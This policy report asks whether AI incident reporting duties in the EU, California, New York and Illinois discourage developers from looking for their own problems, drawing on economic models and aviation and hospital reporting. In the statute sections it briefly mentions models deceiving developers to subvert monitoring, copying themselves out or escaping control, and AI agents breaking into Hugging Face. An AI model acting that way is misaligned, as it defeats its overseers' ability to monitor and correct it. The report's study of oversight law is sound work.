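# Does mandatory AI incident reporting discourage firms from finding their own problems?

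## What must AI companies report, and when does the duty begin?

AI incident reporting means notifying a public authority when an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to causing it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require certain AI companies to make such reports. Some industry voices and scholars object that this duty gives a company a reason not to look for its own problems, because it need not report what it does not know. Others point to aviation and medicine, where reporting is compulsory and much active searching for problems still takes place, and think lawmakers can fix the incentive where it exists.

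The strength of the objection depends first on how the laws are worded. In this report, an *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have. A *near miss* is an incident that could have caused harm but did not, such as an AI agent deleting a hospital's records an hour after someone backed them up. A *flaw* is a weakness that could lead to an incident but has not yet done so, such as a safety filter that a certain phrasing defeats. The *trigger* is the event or knowledge that starts a legal duty to report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses "incident" only for events in which harm occurred, while other definitions include near misses. Each law also sets its own threshold for reporting, and most of these thresholds are high.

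### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets separate reporting duties for two kinds of product. Article 73 covers *high-risk systems*, which are AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and AI inside products that already fall under safety law, such as medical devices. A system's provider is the company that develops it or markets it under its own name. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, the provider must notify national market surveillance authorities of any "serious incident".

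The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

*How to report serious AI incidents*, a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure, extends the definition of a serious incident to systems that "may cause" such harm. The Act's own wording is "leads to", so its definition excludes near misses.

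A provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. In any case, it must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the serious incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete, but the provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in ways that could obscure the cause. The word "aware" is a weak point, because a provider that has heard of a death but never asked whether its system contributed could argue that it does not yet know of a *serious incident*.

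Article 72 weakens that argument. It requires the provider to run a monitoring system after sale, and to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the product's performance for as long as the product is in use. This legal duty to look for problems is separate from the duty to report them, so a provider that neglects it is in breach even if no incident has happened.

In July the EU amended the Act through the "digital omnibus", formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The main change, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, is a delay to most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III. Those obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. Pustozerova and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the date from which Article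 73 applies, and Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, gives the same date for both articles where the AI is inside a regulated product. On this reading, in December 2026 providers must already monitor and report, although most of the standards for building the systems do not yet bind them.

Article 6, which defines which systems are high-risk, is part of Chapter III. If the delay also covers Article 6, a provider could claim that no system is legally high-risk yet and that it has nothing to report. The rules on automatic logging are in Chapter III too. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that these rules require companies to keep logs for at least six months, and that even this may be too short to catch an attack that builds up slowly. Until the rules apply, a provider may have less of the evidence it would need to become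 aware of an incident.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). The final version was planned for early 2026, to apply from August of that year. The draft is meant to clarify terms that the law firm DLA Piper (2025) considers undefined or vague in the Act. It also distinguishes providers' duties from those of businesses that use their systems, and explains how Article 73 fits with other EU reporting rules. AI CERTs, a certification company, notes that the Commission borrowed from existing European schemes for cybersecurity and medical devices, so some firms will recognise the fields on the reporting template.

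Article 55 matters more to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It covers general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, those powerful enough to affect public health, safety or society at large. Their providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Because providers must track incidents as well as report them, the reporting duty itself includes some duty to look for them. The article also requires providers to evaluate their models and conduct adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave (Foo, 2025, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*). The omnibus did not delay these duties, according to the National Law Review.

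Article 55 sets no number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can sign to show compliance, fills the gap in its Commitment 9. A signatory sends a first report within these limits, counted from when it becomes aware of its model's involvement:

- 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model or a model copying itself out
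- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Signatories then provide updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The cybersecurity item can apply before anyone is hurt. The Code also suggests that signatories look for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and make it easy for customers and outsiders to report what they have seen.

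Reports under Article 55 go to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. Since the omnibus, the office also receives Article 73 reports from companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as part of an expanded enforcement role. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National law sets the penalties for missed Article 73 reports. As act legal notes, the Commission says in its reporting template for systemic-risk models that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason not to report, but it does not give companies immunity.

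### Three state laws and a vetoed bill

The American laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's legislature passed the first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened experts whose recommendations included incident reporting. The result was SB 53, which the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

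New York and Illinois followed with laws that reuse most of the Californian text. The table is based on the statutes: *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's database copy of the Californian law; the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote that state's RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. The SB 1047 column is based on the bill's final text.

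| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | Learning of a safety incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | Discovering a critical safety incident | Determining that one occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
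| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
| Recipient* | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Confidentiality | No rule took effect | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests |
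| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Duty to test or be audited | Risk assessment before release; yearly outside audit | Must follow its own published safety framework; no audit | Must follow its own published safety framework; no audit | Own framework and yearly outside audit, both from 2028 |

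*The 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police.

Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline for New York, but City & State New York (2025) reported that legislators won back the 72 hours and the reasonable-belief standard. They conceded on penalties, and the later amendment cut the maximums from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

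All three laws require every frontier developer, meaning anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report. But only *large* frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, can be fined under these laws for failing to do so.

Confidentiality has limits too. The exemptions prevent journalists and competitors from obtaining reports through records requests. The agencies will publish only anonymised yearly totals, but they may pass a report to other parts of government. None of the three texts includes an evidentiary privilege, which would keep a report out of court, or a safe harbor, which would reduce the penalties for a company that finds, reports and fixes its own problem.

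All three laws define a *critical safety incident* in the same way, as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
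4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have either given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

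The first three categories therefore apply only when there is actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best model in the world and nobody was injured, the first category would not cover it. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone, the company would not have to report it under the second or third. SB 1047 would have covered more events, including the theft or escape of weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, as long as the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

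Only the fourth category covers near misses, and it has many conditions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies these conditions to the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and concludes that the state laws arguably did not require a report. Arnold and Llerena also object more generally that the duty to report depends on whether the model was deceptive and whether its behaviour shows increased risk, when these facts often emerge only from an investigation and the report is supposed to help bring them out.

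### Which duties can a company avoid by not looking?

Most of the events on these lists are harms that have already occurred, and a company gains little by not knowing about them. Victims, police and reporters will make fifty casualties or a failed power grid public, and all three states also let members of the public file reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Those sources should be enough for a visible disaster. The reporting period starts only when the company discovers the incident, so inattention can delay a report, but the company will usually learn the facts anyway.

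The exception is harm whose connection to a model stays hidden. If a chatbot helped someone make a weapon, the only evidence of its role may be in the developer's logs. A developer that never searches them may never discover that the attack was a critical safety incident, even if the attack is widely known. In such cases, the duty to report depends in practice on what the developer knows, as do the duties described next.

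Some reporting duties begin when a company learns something that only it can learn. The clearest case is deception by a model during internal use, which no outsider sees. Article 20 of the EU AI Act, one of the delayed provisions, creates another such duty. A provider that becomes aware that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate and inform the authorities, even if no harm has followed. This is close to a duty to report flaws. Whether such duties ever begin depends largely on detection effort, meaning what a company spends on testing, monitoring and investigation.

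New York and Illinois make the reporting duty harder to evade by starting it at reasonable belief. Under California's "discovering" standard, a company with alarming logs might put off the meeting where it would have to decide whether an incident had occurred. Under the other two laws, the logs are enough if they would lead a reasonable person to believe that an incident had occurred. But the developer must still have *learned* those facts, so the stricter standard doesn't reach a company that refuses to collect them.

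The widest gap is in the duties that apply only if a company has assessed its risks. Each state law requires large developers to send the authorities a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Arnold and Llerena point out that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment, and no law sets minimum requirements for that assessment, the company has an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously.

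The state laws work against the incentive to avoid finding problems by requiring a safety framework. A large developer must publish how it assesses dangerous capabilities, manages the risks of internal use and identifies critical safety incidents. It must then follow that framework or face the same fines as for a missed report, so a developer that has promised quarterly tests cannot quietly drop them. But the developer decides what to promise, and no state sets a minimum amount of testing. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as designed this way, with the state trusting companies to choose their own risk practices and relying on public bodies to check their claims.

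Illinois's law is the first in any state to require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. From 2028, companies must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs. The audit covers compliance with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, but incident reporting is in a different section. An auditor would therefore check whether a company followed its stated process for identifying incidents, but would have no express mandate to look for unreported ones.

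European law places firmer obligations on companies to look for problems. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing of the most powerful models, and Article 72 requires continuous monitoring of high-risk systems. A frontier developer that sells in both Europe and the United States must therefore look for problems under European law, and what it finds may trigger a reporting deadline in California, New York or Illinois.

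## Why might a duty to report make a company look less?

A company that finds a flaw in its own system has to pay for the repair. If it must also report the flaw, it may face legal fees, questions from a regulator, lost customers and lawsuits. A company that never looked avoids all this unless the flaw later causes trouble. Whether that is enough to stop a company from testing depends on the amounts involved.

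### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has a serious flaw. A test that would certainly find the flaw costs $2 million, and the repair costs $5 million. If the developer misses the flaw, it will later lose $30 million in business and compensation.

With no duty to report, a developer that skips the test has a 20% chance of losing 30, for an expected cost of 6. Testing costs 2 plus a 20% chance of paying 5 for the repair, for an expected cost of 3, so the developer saves 3 by testing. If it must report any flaw it finds, and reporting costs it 20, the expected cost of testing rises to 7 (2 plus 20% of 25), while skipping the test still costs 6. A developer that cares only about its expected costs will then stop testing, and any flaw will stay in the product.

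Each row below the second changes one number and keeps the rest.

| Situation | Average cost without testing | Average cost with testing | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Duty to report, at a cost of 20 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Reporting costs 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Expected penalty of 3 for not testing | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Missed flaw costs 45, because outsiders are likelier to find it | 9 | 7 | 2 |
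| Developer can hide the finding at an expected cost of 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

With the original figures, the duty deters the company from running the test only if reporting costs more than 15, half of what the missed flaw would cost. Filing a confidential notice with a state agency is unlikely to cost that much in itself, so most of the cost would have to come from what happens after the report.

In the last row, the developer tests the product, fixes the flaw and tells nobody. The authorities and other companies learn nothing, but the product is safer than if the developer had never tested it.

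The example also assumes that the duty covers flaws, while most duties in the AI laws cover incidents. If the developer must report only when a missed flaw causes an incident too visible to overlook, a developer that skips the test bears the reporting cost. Its average cost is 20% of 50, or 10, while testing and repairing in time still costs 3. The gain from testing rises from 3 to 7, so this duty strengthens the reason to look for flaws early. But it can discourage the developer from investigating after harm has occurred, when only its own logs would connect the harm to the model.

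### The general model

The example assumes that reporting has a cost. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) derive that cost from customers buying less of a product when they learn it is dangerous.

Each firm in the model makes a different product and does not know h, the average harm the product will do to a buyer. The firm can pay k to find out. Buyers know how harm varies across products, but they cannot tell what h is for a particular product or whether the firm has tested it. The firm's profit, π(h), falls as buyers expect more harm.

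Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests must publish the result, so before testing it can expect a profit of E(π(h)), where E stands for the average over all possible results. A firm that does not test sells to buyers who assume average harm, and earns π(E(h)). The information is therefore worth

E(π(h)) − π(E(h))

and the firm tests if k is no higher than this. The value is always positive in the model, because a firm that knows h can choose a better price. Even firms that must publish bad news have some reason to test.

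Under voluntary disclosure, a firm publishes good results and withholds bad ones. Buyers become wary of silence, but they cannot tell whether a silent firm is hiding bad results or never tested. Testing is therefore worth more than it would be under mandatory disclosure. A firm with bad results earns more than it would if it had to publish them, and a firm that has not tested earns less, because buyers suspect it of hiding something.

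A made-up example shows how much more testing can be worth when firms may hide bad results. Suppose that a product's harm, h, is equally likely to be 0 or 4 and that profit is (10 − h)²/4, a formula that follows from a straight-line demand curve. A product earns 25 if buyers know it is safe, 9 if they know it is harmful, and 16 if they assume the average harm of 2. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 17 on average, compared with 16 if it doesn't test, so testing is worth 1. Suppose instead that firms can keep quiet and that two-thirds of them test. Half of the silent firms are then hiding bad news and half never tested, so buyers expect a harm of 3 from a silent firm's product, and it earns 12.25. Testing gives a firm an even chance of earning 25 instead, which is worth about 6.4.

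The extra testing under voluntary disclosure does not always leave society better off, because firms keep the bad results secret. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall, and they found no simple condition for telling which. The advantage of voluntary disclosure in their model is that buyers learn about more safe products, but the model does not let firms repair a product after testing it. This is a serious omission for AI, because repair is a large part of why developers test and why others want them to.

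Liability changes the result only when it is strict. Under *negligence*, a firm pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Firms in the model take that care, so they never pay, and the results above still hold. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for harm however careful it was. Buyers then expect full compensation and do not mind the risk, so bad news does not reduce the firm's sales and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. The firm still has a reason to test, because it will pay for the harm and wants to set its price accordingly.

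The problem also disappears if the state can regulate how much firms test. It can then order the right amount of testing and require firms to publish the results without discouraging them from looking. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators usually know enough to do this. They mention an American rule that makes bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Deciding how much adversarial testing is enough for a general-purpose AI model is much harder.

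Several of the economic model's assumptions fit AI poorly. It assumes that all harm falls on buyers, but the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer. Customers may care less about dangers to strangers, so reports of them may reduce sales less. The developer then loses less by reporting, but it also has less commercial reason to look. Strict liability helps here only if victims can trace the harm to the developer's AI and the developer can afford to pay, which is doubtful for a catastrophe. The economic model also assumes that disclosure reaches the public, while the American state laws keep individual reports confidential. Much of the cost of reporting would therefore have to come from regulators, courts or leaks.

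Testing is also simpler in the theoretical model, where one payment reveals the exact risk, than in an AI company. A developer makes many smaller choices about how hard to probe an AI system and which logs to read, and no test settles how dangerous the system is. A regulator can easily check whether a company ran a test, but it would struggle to notice that the test was weak.

### When penalties discourage checking

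Liability can discourage checking even where nobody has to report anything. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) studied this problem for companies whose employees break the law, and *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) developed the analysis. A company that monitors its staff deters some misconduct, but it also produces evidence of the misconduct that remains, which prosecutors can subpoena.

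Arlen and Kraakman give an example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities catch one in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the authorities catch half of them, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring prevents two offences but leaves the company worse off. Raising the fine increases the company's loss from monitoring, because it expects to pay more fines when it monitors.

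Polinsky and Shavell find that disclosure rules make no difference under strict liability, but they assume that a company pays for all the harm it causes, whether or not it has investigated. Arlen and Kraakman assume that it pays only when the authorities detect the offence, and that its own checks make detection more likely. Arlen and Kraakman's assumptions are closer to the position of an AI developer whose logs hold the only proof that its model contributed to a crime.

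Arlen and Kraakman's solution is to make liability depend on whether the company monitored properly. A company that expects to pay twice the cost of monitoring in penalties if it neglects this duty, and no penalties if it fulfils it, will monitor. Courts have to be able to recognise proper monitoring, but Arlen and Kraakman think even a badly specified duty would lead to some monitoring. They prefer a mixed system in which penalties start high and are reduced, but not eliminated, for companies that monitor and report.

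In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1991) set out a theory of discounts for self-reporting. A person who confesses pays the penalty he could have expected, on average, if he had kept quiet. If he had a 10% chance of being caught and fined $10 million, he would pay $1 million. He is no worse off for confessing, and the authorities save the cost of investigating him.

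But people in this model already know what they did, whereas a company may have to spend money to find out, and the discount doesn't cover that expense. The discount removes the legal disadvantage of looking if the law punishes ignorance as much as silence. But if the law punishes only companies that knew and said nothing, a company can avoid even the reduced penalty by not looking.

Enforcing a duty to report more strictly can lead firms to test less. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a firm that may test its product, as a drug company does in a clinical trial, and an inspector who may later discover that the product is harmful. The firm pays a fine if it knew about the harm. In the model, stricter enforcement makes firms more honest about the results they have, but it also reduces testing. One reason is that firms profit less from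 hiding bad results. Another is that an inspection that finds nothing reassures the public, which makes it more profitable to sell an untested product.

The best fine in this model can therefore be lower than the highest fine available. This is a reason to set penalties carefully rather than to leave the duty unenforced, since Dahm and colleagues found that enforcement often improved welfare in the examples they explored.

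Their model also implies that a fine must be large to prevent concealment. If the inspector has a 20% chance of discovering the truth, the fine has to be at least four times the profit the firm would earn by staying silent. For a developer with $10 million of profit at stake, that would be $40 million. The three state laws cap fines at $1 million to $3 million. With fines that low, a developer is more likely to find a problem and hide it than to avoid looking for one.

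### Looking, recording and telling

People who worry about reporting duties for AI often merge three claims: that companies will look for problems less, write less down, or tell outsiders less. The evidence and remedies differ for each claim.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) warns that if the law makes developers disclose what their safety tests find, some may avoid rigorous testing. But the paper, whose authors included researchers at Google DeepMind, supports reporting, and the warning is one sentence in a list of challenges. The paper also describes an opposite effect, in which outside scrutiny pushes less cautious developers to invest more in safety.

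Arnold and Llerena make a narrower version of this argument in their July 2026 article, objecting to duties that begin only when a company has carried out an optional risk assessment. They want minimum requirements for those assessments and a broader duty to report. According to LawAI, where Arnold works, he repeated the call for mandatory incident reporting at an event.

Trade associations have mostly complained that reporting duties are vague or burdensome, rather than that they discourage firms from looking for problems. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of eight associations against SB 1047 (CalChamber 2024). Their letter called the bill's definition of a safety incident vague because it covered "unsafe" behaviour by a model without saying what that meant. They also feared that the duty would make developers look too much, since developers of open-source models would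 have to monitor everything that others did with them. The coalition did not argue in the letter that developers would test less. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* similarly called it burdensome to report incidents involving modified versions of a model.

The objections to New York's RAISE Act were similar. The Consumer Technology Association complained in its *Memorandum in Opposition* that developers would have to account for theoretical incidents that might be impossible to track. A joint letter, R Street Institute's *Multi association letter RAISE Act* (2025), objected to compulsory testing protocols and yearly audits, which are among the measures that could stop a company from choosing not to look for problems. CCIA (2025), which represents computer and communications companies, also objected to liability for what third parties do with a model. BSA (2025),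 a software industry association, asked the European Commission to align the duty in the EU's Article 73 with existing rules and to be proportionate about which incidents count as serious.

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep looking. A model that fails at its work loses customers, and much of the testing that finds dangerous behaviour also helps engineers improve the product. Outsiders may also find a problem even if the developer doesn't look for it. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, makes this point about cybersecurity in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). If he is right about AI too, a developer loses a lot by not knowing about a flaw, as in the row of the table where a missed flaw costs 45.

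These reasons to look are strongest for faults that customers notice. They are much weaker for finding out whether a model deceives its developer during internal use or could help a stranger build a weapon. A company can sell a lot of software without ever testing for either, so these are the problems a reporting duty could most easily discourage it from looking for.

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he argues that companies hesitate to document incidents because plaintiffs can obtain the documents in a lawsuit. An honest account of what went wrong is useful to engineers, but also to the plaintiffs' lawyers. He cites a March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction as a sign that courts increasingly treat software as a product that can be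 defective. About two thousand similar lawsuits are pending.

This risk comes from liability law, so it would remain even if lawmakers repealed every duty to report AI incidents. A reporting duty can add to the risk by requiring a dated account of the event. But engineers need some record of a failure in order to fix it, and McGregor observes that many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and model flaws without calling them incidents. A problem labeled a bug may never reach the lawyer who decides what to tell the state, even if the bug report contains facts that would start the reporting deadline in New York or Illinois.

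Records can also help a company in court. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national incident database, told Bloomberg Government that a company has evidence it acted reasonably if it learned from reported incidents and made improvements. That evidence is a good defence against a negligence claim but little help under strict liability, where the company has to pay for the harm however reasonably it behaved.

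Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in the same article that reporting to such a database could expose companies to litigation, and that sweeping requirements can produce information of little use. He would focus on critical incidents. He did not predict there that companies would test less. As the worked example shows, a company that fears lawsuits may still test if it expects reporting to cost less than it would otherwise gain by testing.

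Companies' reluctance to disclose problems is also a reason to make reporting compulsory. Colman notes that when companies hide a security breach, only the attackers know about it. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that responsible companies suffer too, because without good statistics the public blames them for harm done by the industry's least responsible company.

Lawmakers can make reporting less risky for companies by keeping reports confidential. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an amendment to SB 53 replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries for the state. This protects a developer from bad publicity but does little to address Thierer's concern about litigation. Without an evidentiary privilege, a plaintiff can still ask a court to order the company to hand over its own copy.

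## What do aviation, hospitals and cybersecurity show?

Supporters of AI incident reporting often point to industries that have reported their failures for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared nine of them in the United States, including nuclear power, dams and pesticides. It found that most reporting systems either help an industry learn from failures or hold companies to account for them, but few do both, because people who expect a fine will not volunteer information. Compulsory reporting generally covers severe harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary.

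Wei and Heim compared how these systems work but did not measure whether companies searched less for problems once they had to report them. No field has much evidence on that question. Researchers know much more about whether people write problems down and whether they tell anyone.

### Aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

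The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, asked the space agency NASA to build a reporting system. NASA employs aviation researchers but cannot punish pilots. The FAA recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

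Anyone can send NASA a report, though most come from pilots, cabin crew, controllers and mechanics. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may call the reporter with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details, returns the slip with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original report. If a report describes a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it.

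Reporters also get some protection from punishment. As NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out, the FAA may still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years
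- the person filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it

Under the "should have known" wording, a pilot who ignores an obvious sign of a mistake can lose the waiver, so the rule does not reward careless ignorance. The system does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards any report of one to the relevant agency with the reporter's name still on it.

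ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now usually receives more than 10,000, for a total of over 2.3 million. In February 2026, a slower month, airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 of the 8,846 reports and mechanics filed 260. These numbers show that many people will admit mistakes when doing so is safe and even useful to them, but not how many mistakes go unreported or whether airlines look harder for hazards because ASRS exists.

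The system is voluntary and mainly protects individuals. Airlines must also report certain accidents and collisions, so aviation is not an example of an industry that managed without mandatory reporting. The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, a separate scheme for companies, is a closer model for an AI developer. Under this program, the FAA forgoes civil penalties when an airline or manufacturer finds, reports and corrects its own violation.

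The European Union requires reporting and protects reporters in the same law. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, controllers and other staff to report listed safety events within 72 hours, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to inform the national authority, and must analyse the event and follow up on any risk it finds. Subject to national criminal law, authorities may not bring proceedings over an unintended breach that they learned of only through the report. Employers may not punish the reporter. Neither protection covers wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. The regulation shows that a legislature can make reporting compulsory while limiting the use of reports against the staff who file them, although here too the law mainly protects staff rather than the airline.

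Confidentiality does not guarantee that companies will take part. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, but Wei and Heim note that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it ineffective.

Almost all of the aviation evidence is about whether people report problems they already know about. A pilot who descends too low often knows it within seconds and only has to decide whether to report it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, but few crews need a testing programme to detect such a collision. An AI developer, by contrast, may have to pay for months of testing before it learns that its model deceives people.

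Pilots are also aboard the aircraft, so they have a personal interest in removing hazards, and their unions help run some of the FAA's voluntary programmes. Wei and Heim point out that AI companies have virtually no unions, and that competition may make developers less willing to share what they know.

### Hospitals and medical devices

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals send reports and analyses of their errors to a *patient safety organisation*, an outside body that studies such material from many hospitals. This material is legally privileged, so plaintiffs cannot obtain it or use it in court, with narrow exceptions. They can still obtain the patient's medical record, and the hospital must still make any report that state or federal law requires.

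Fear of lawsuits seems to affect whether doctors report incidents. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. The survey covered only what physicians said they would do, but federal investigators have since measured what hospitals record and report.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had physicians read the records of 780 patients who were in hospital in October 2008 and covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. The physicians found 293 events in which care had harmed a patient, and investigators asked the hospitals which of these were in their incident reporting systems. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimates that the systems had captured 14%. Staff had not thought most of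 the other events were reportable.

HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012) examined 293 cases of patient harm. State law required hospitals to report 35 of them, and they reported three. For 31 of the other 32, the hospital's own system contained no sign that staff had recognised the event. HHS OIG concluded that hospitals were mostly failing to identify harm rather than hiding harm they knew about.

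The hospitals did not report these events because they did not know about them, and they did not know mainly because staff had not recorded them. Six of the 32 unreported events contributed to a death, and others required life-sustaining treatment. Staff had treated these patients and must have seen that something was wrong, but they regarded it as a complication of the illness or the treatment and filed nothing. The evidence therefore fits what critics of reporting duties would predict less well than it first appears to.

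The same data allow a rough test of whether the reporting duty discouraged hospitals from recording events. Hospitals' own systems contained four of the 35 events that states required hospitals to report, or 11%, compared with 14% of all events. If the duty had strongly discouraged recording, the gap should have been larger. Thirty-five events are too few to rule out a smaller effect, and 22 of them came from Pennsylvania.

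*Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a later HHS OIG study of 770 patients discharged in October 2018, found that hospitals often missed events because they defined harm narrowly. It counted all of a hospital's surveillance systems, while the earlier study counted only incident reports, so the improvement from 14% is partly due to the change in method. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that it was unclear whether hospitals had captured another 16% of events. Hospitals found most of the 94 events they definitely captured by searching for them. Reviews of medical records flagged 54%, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%.

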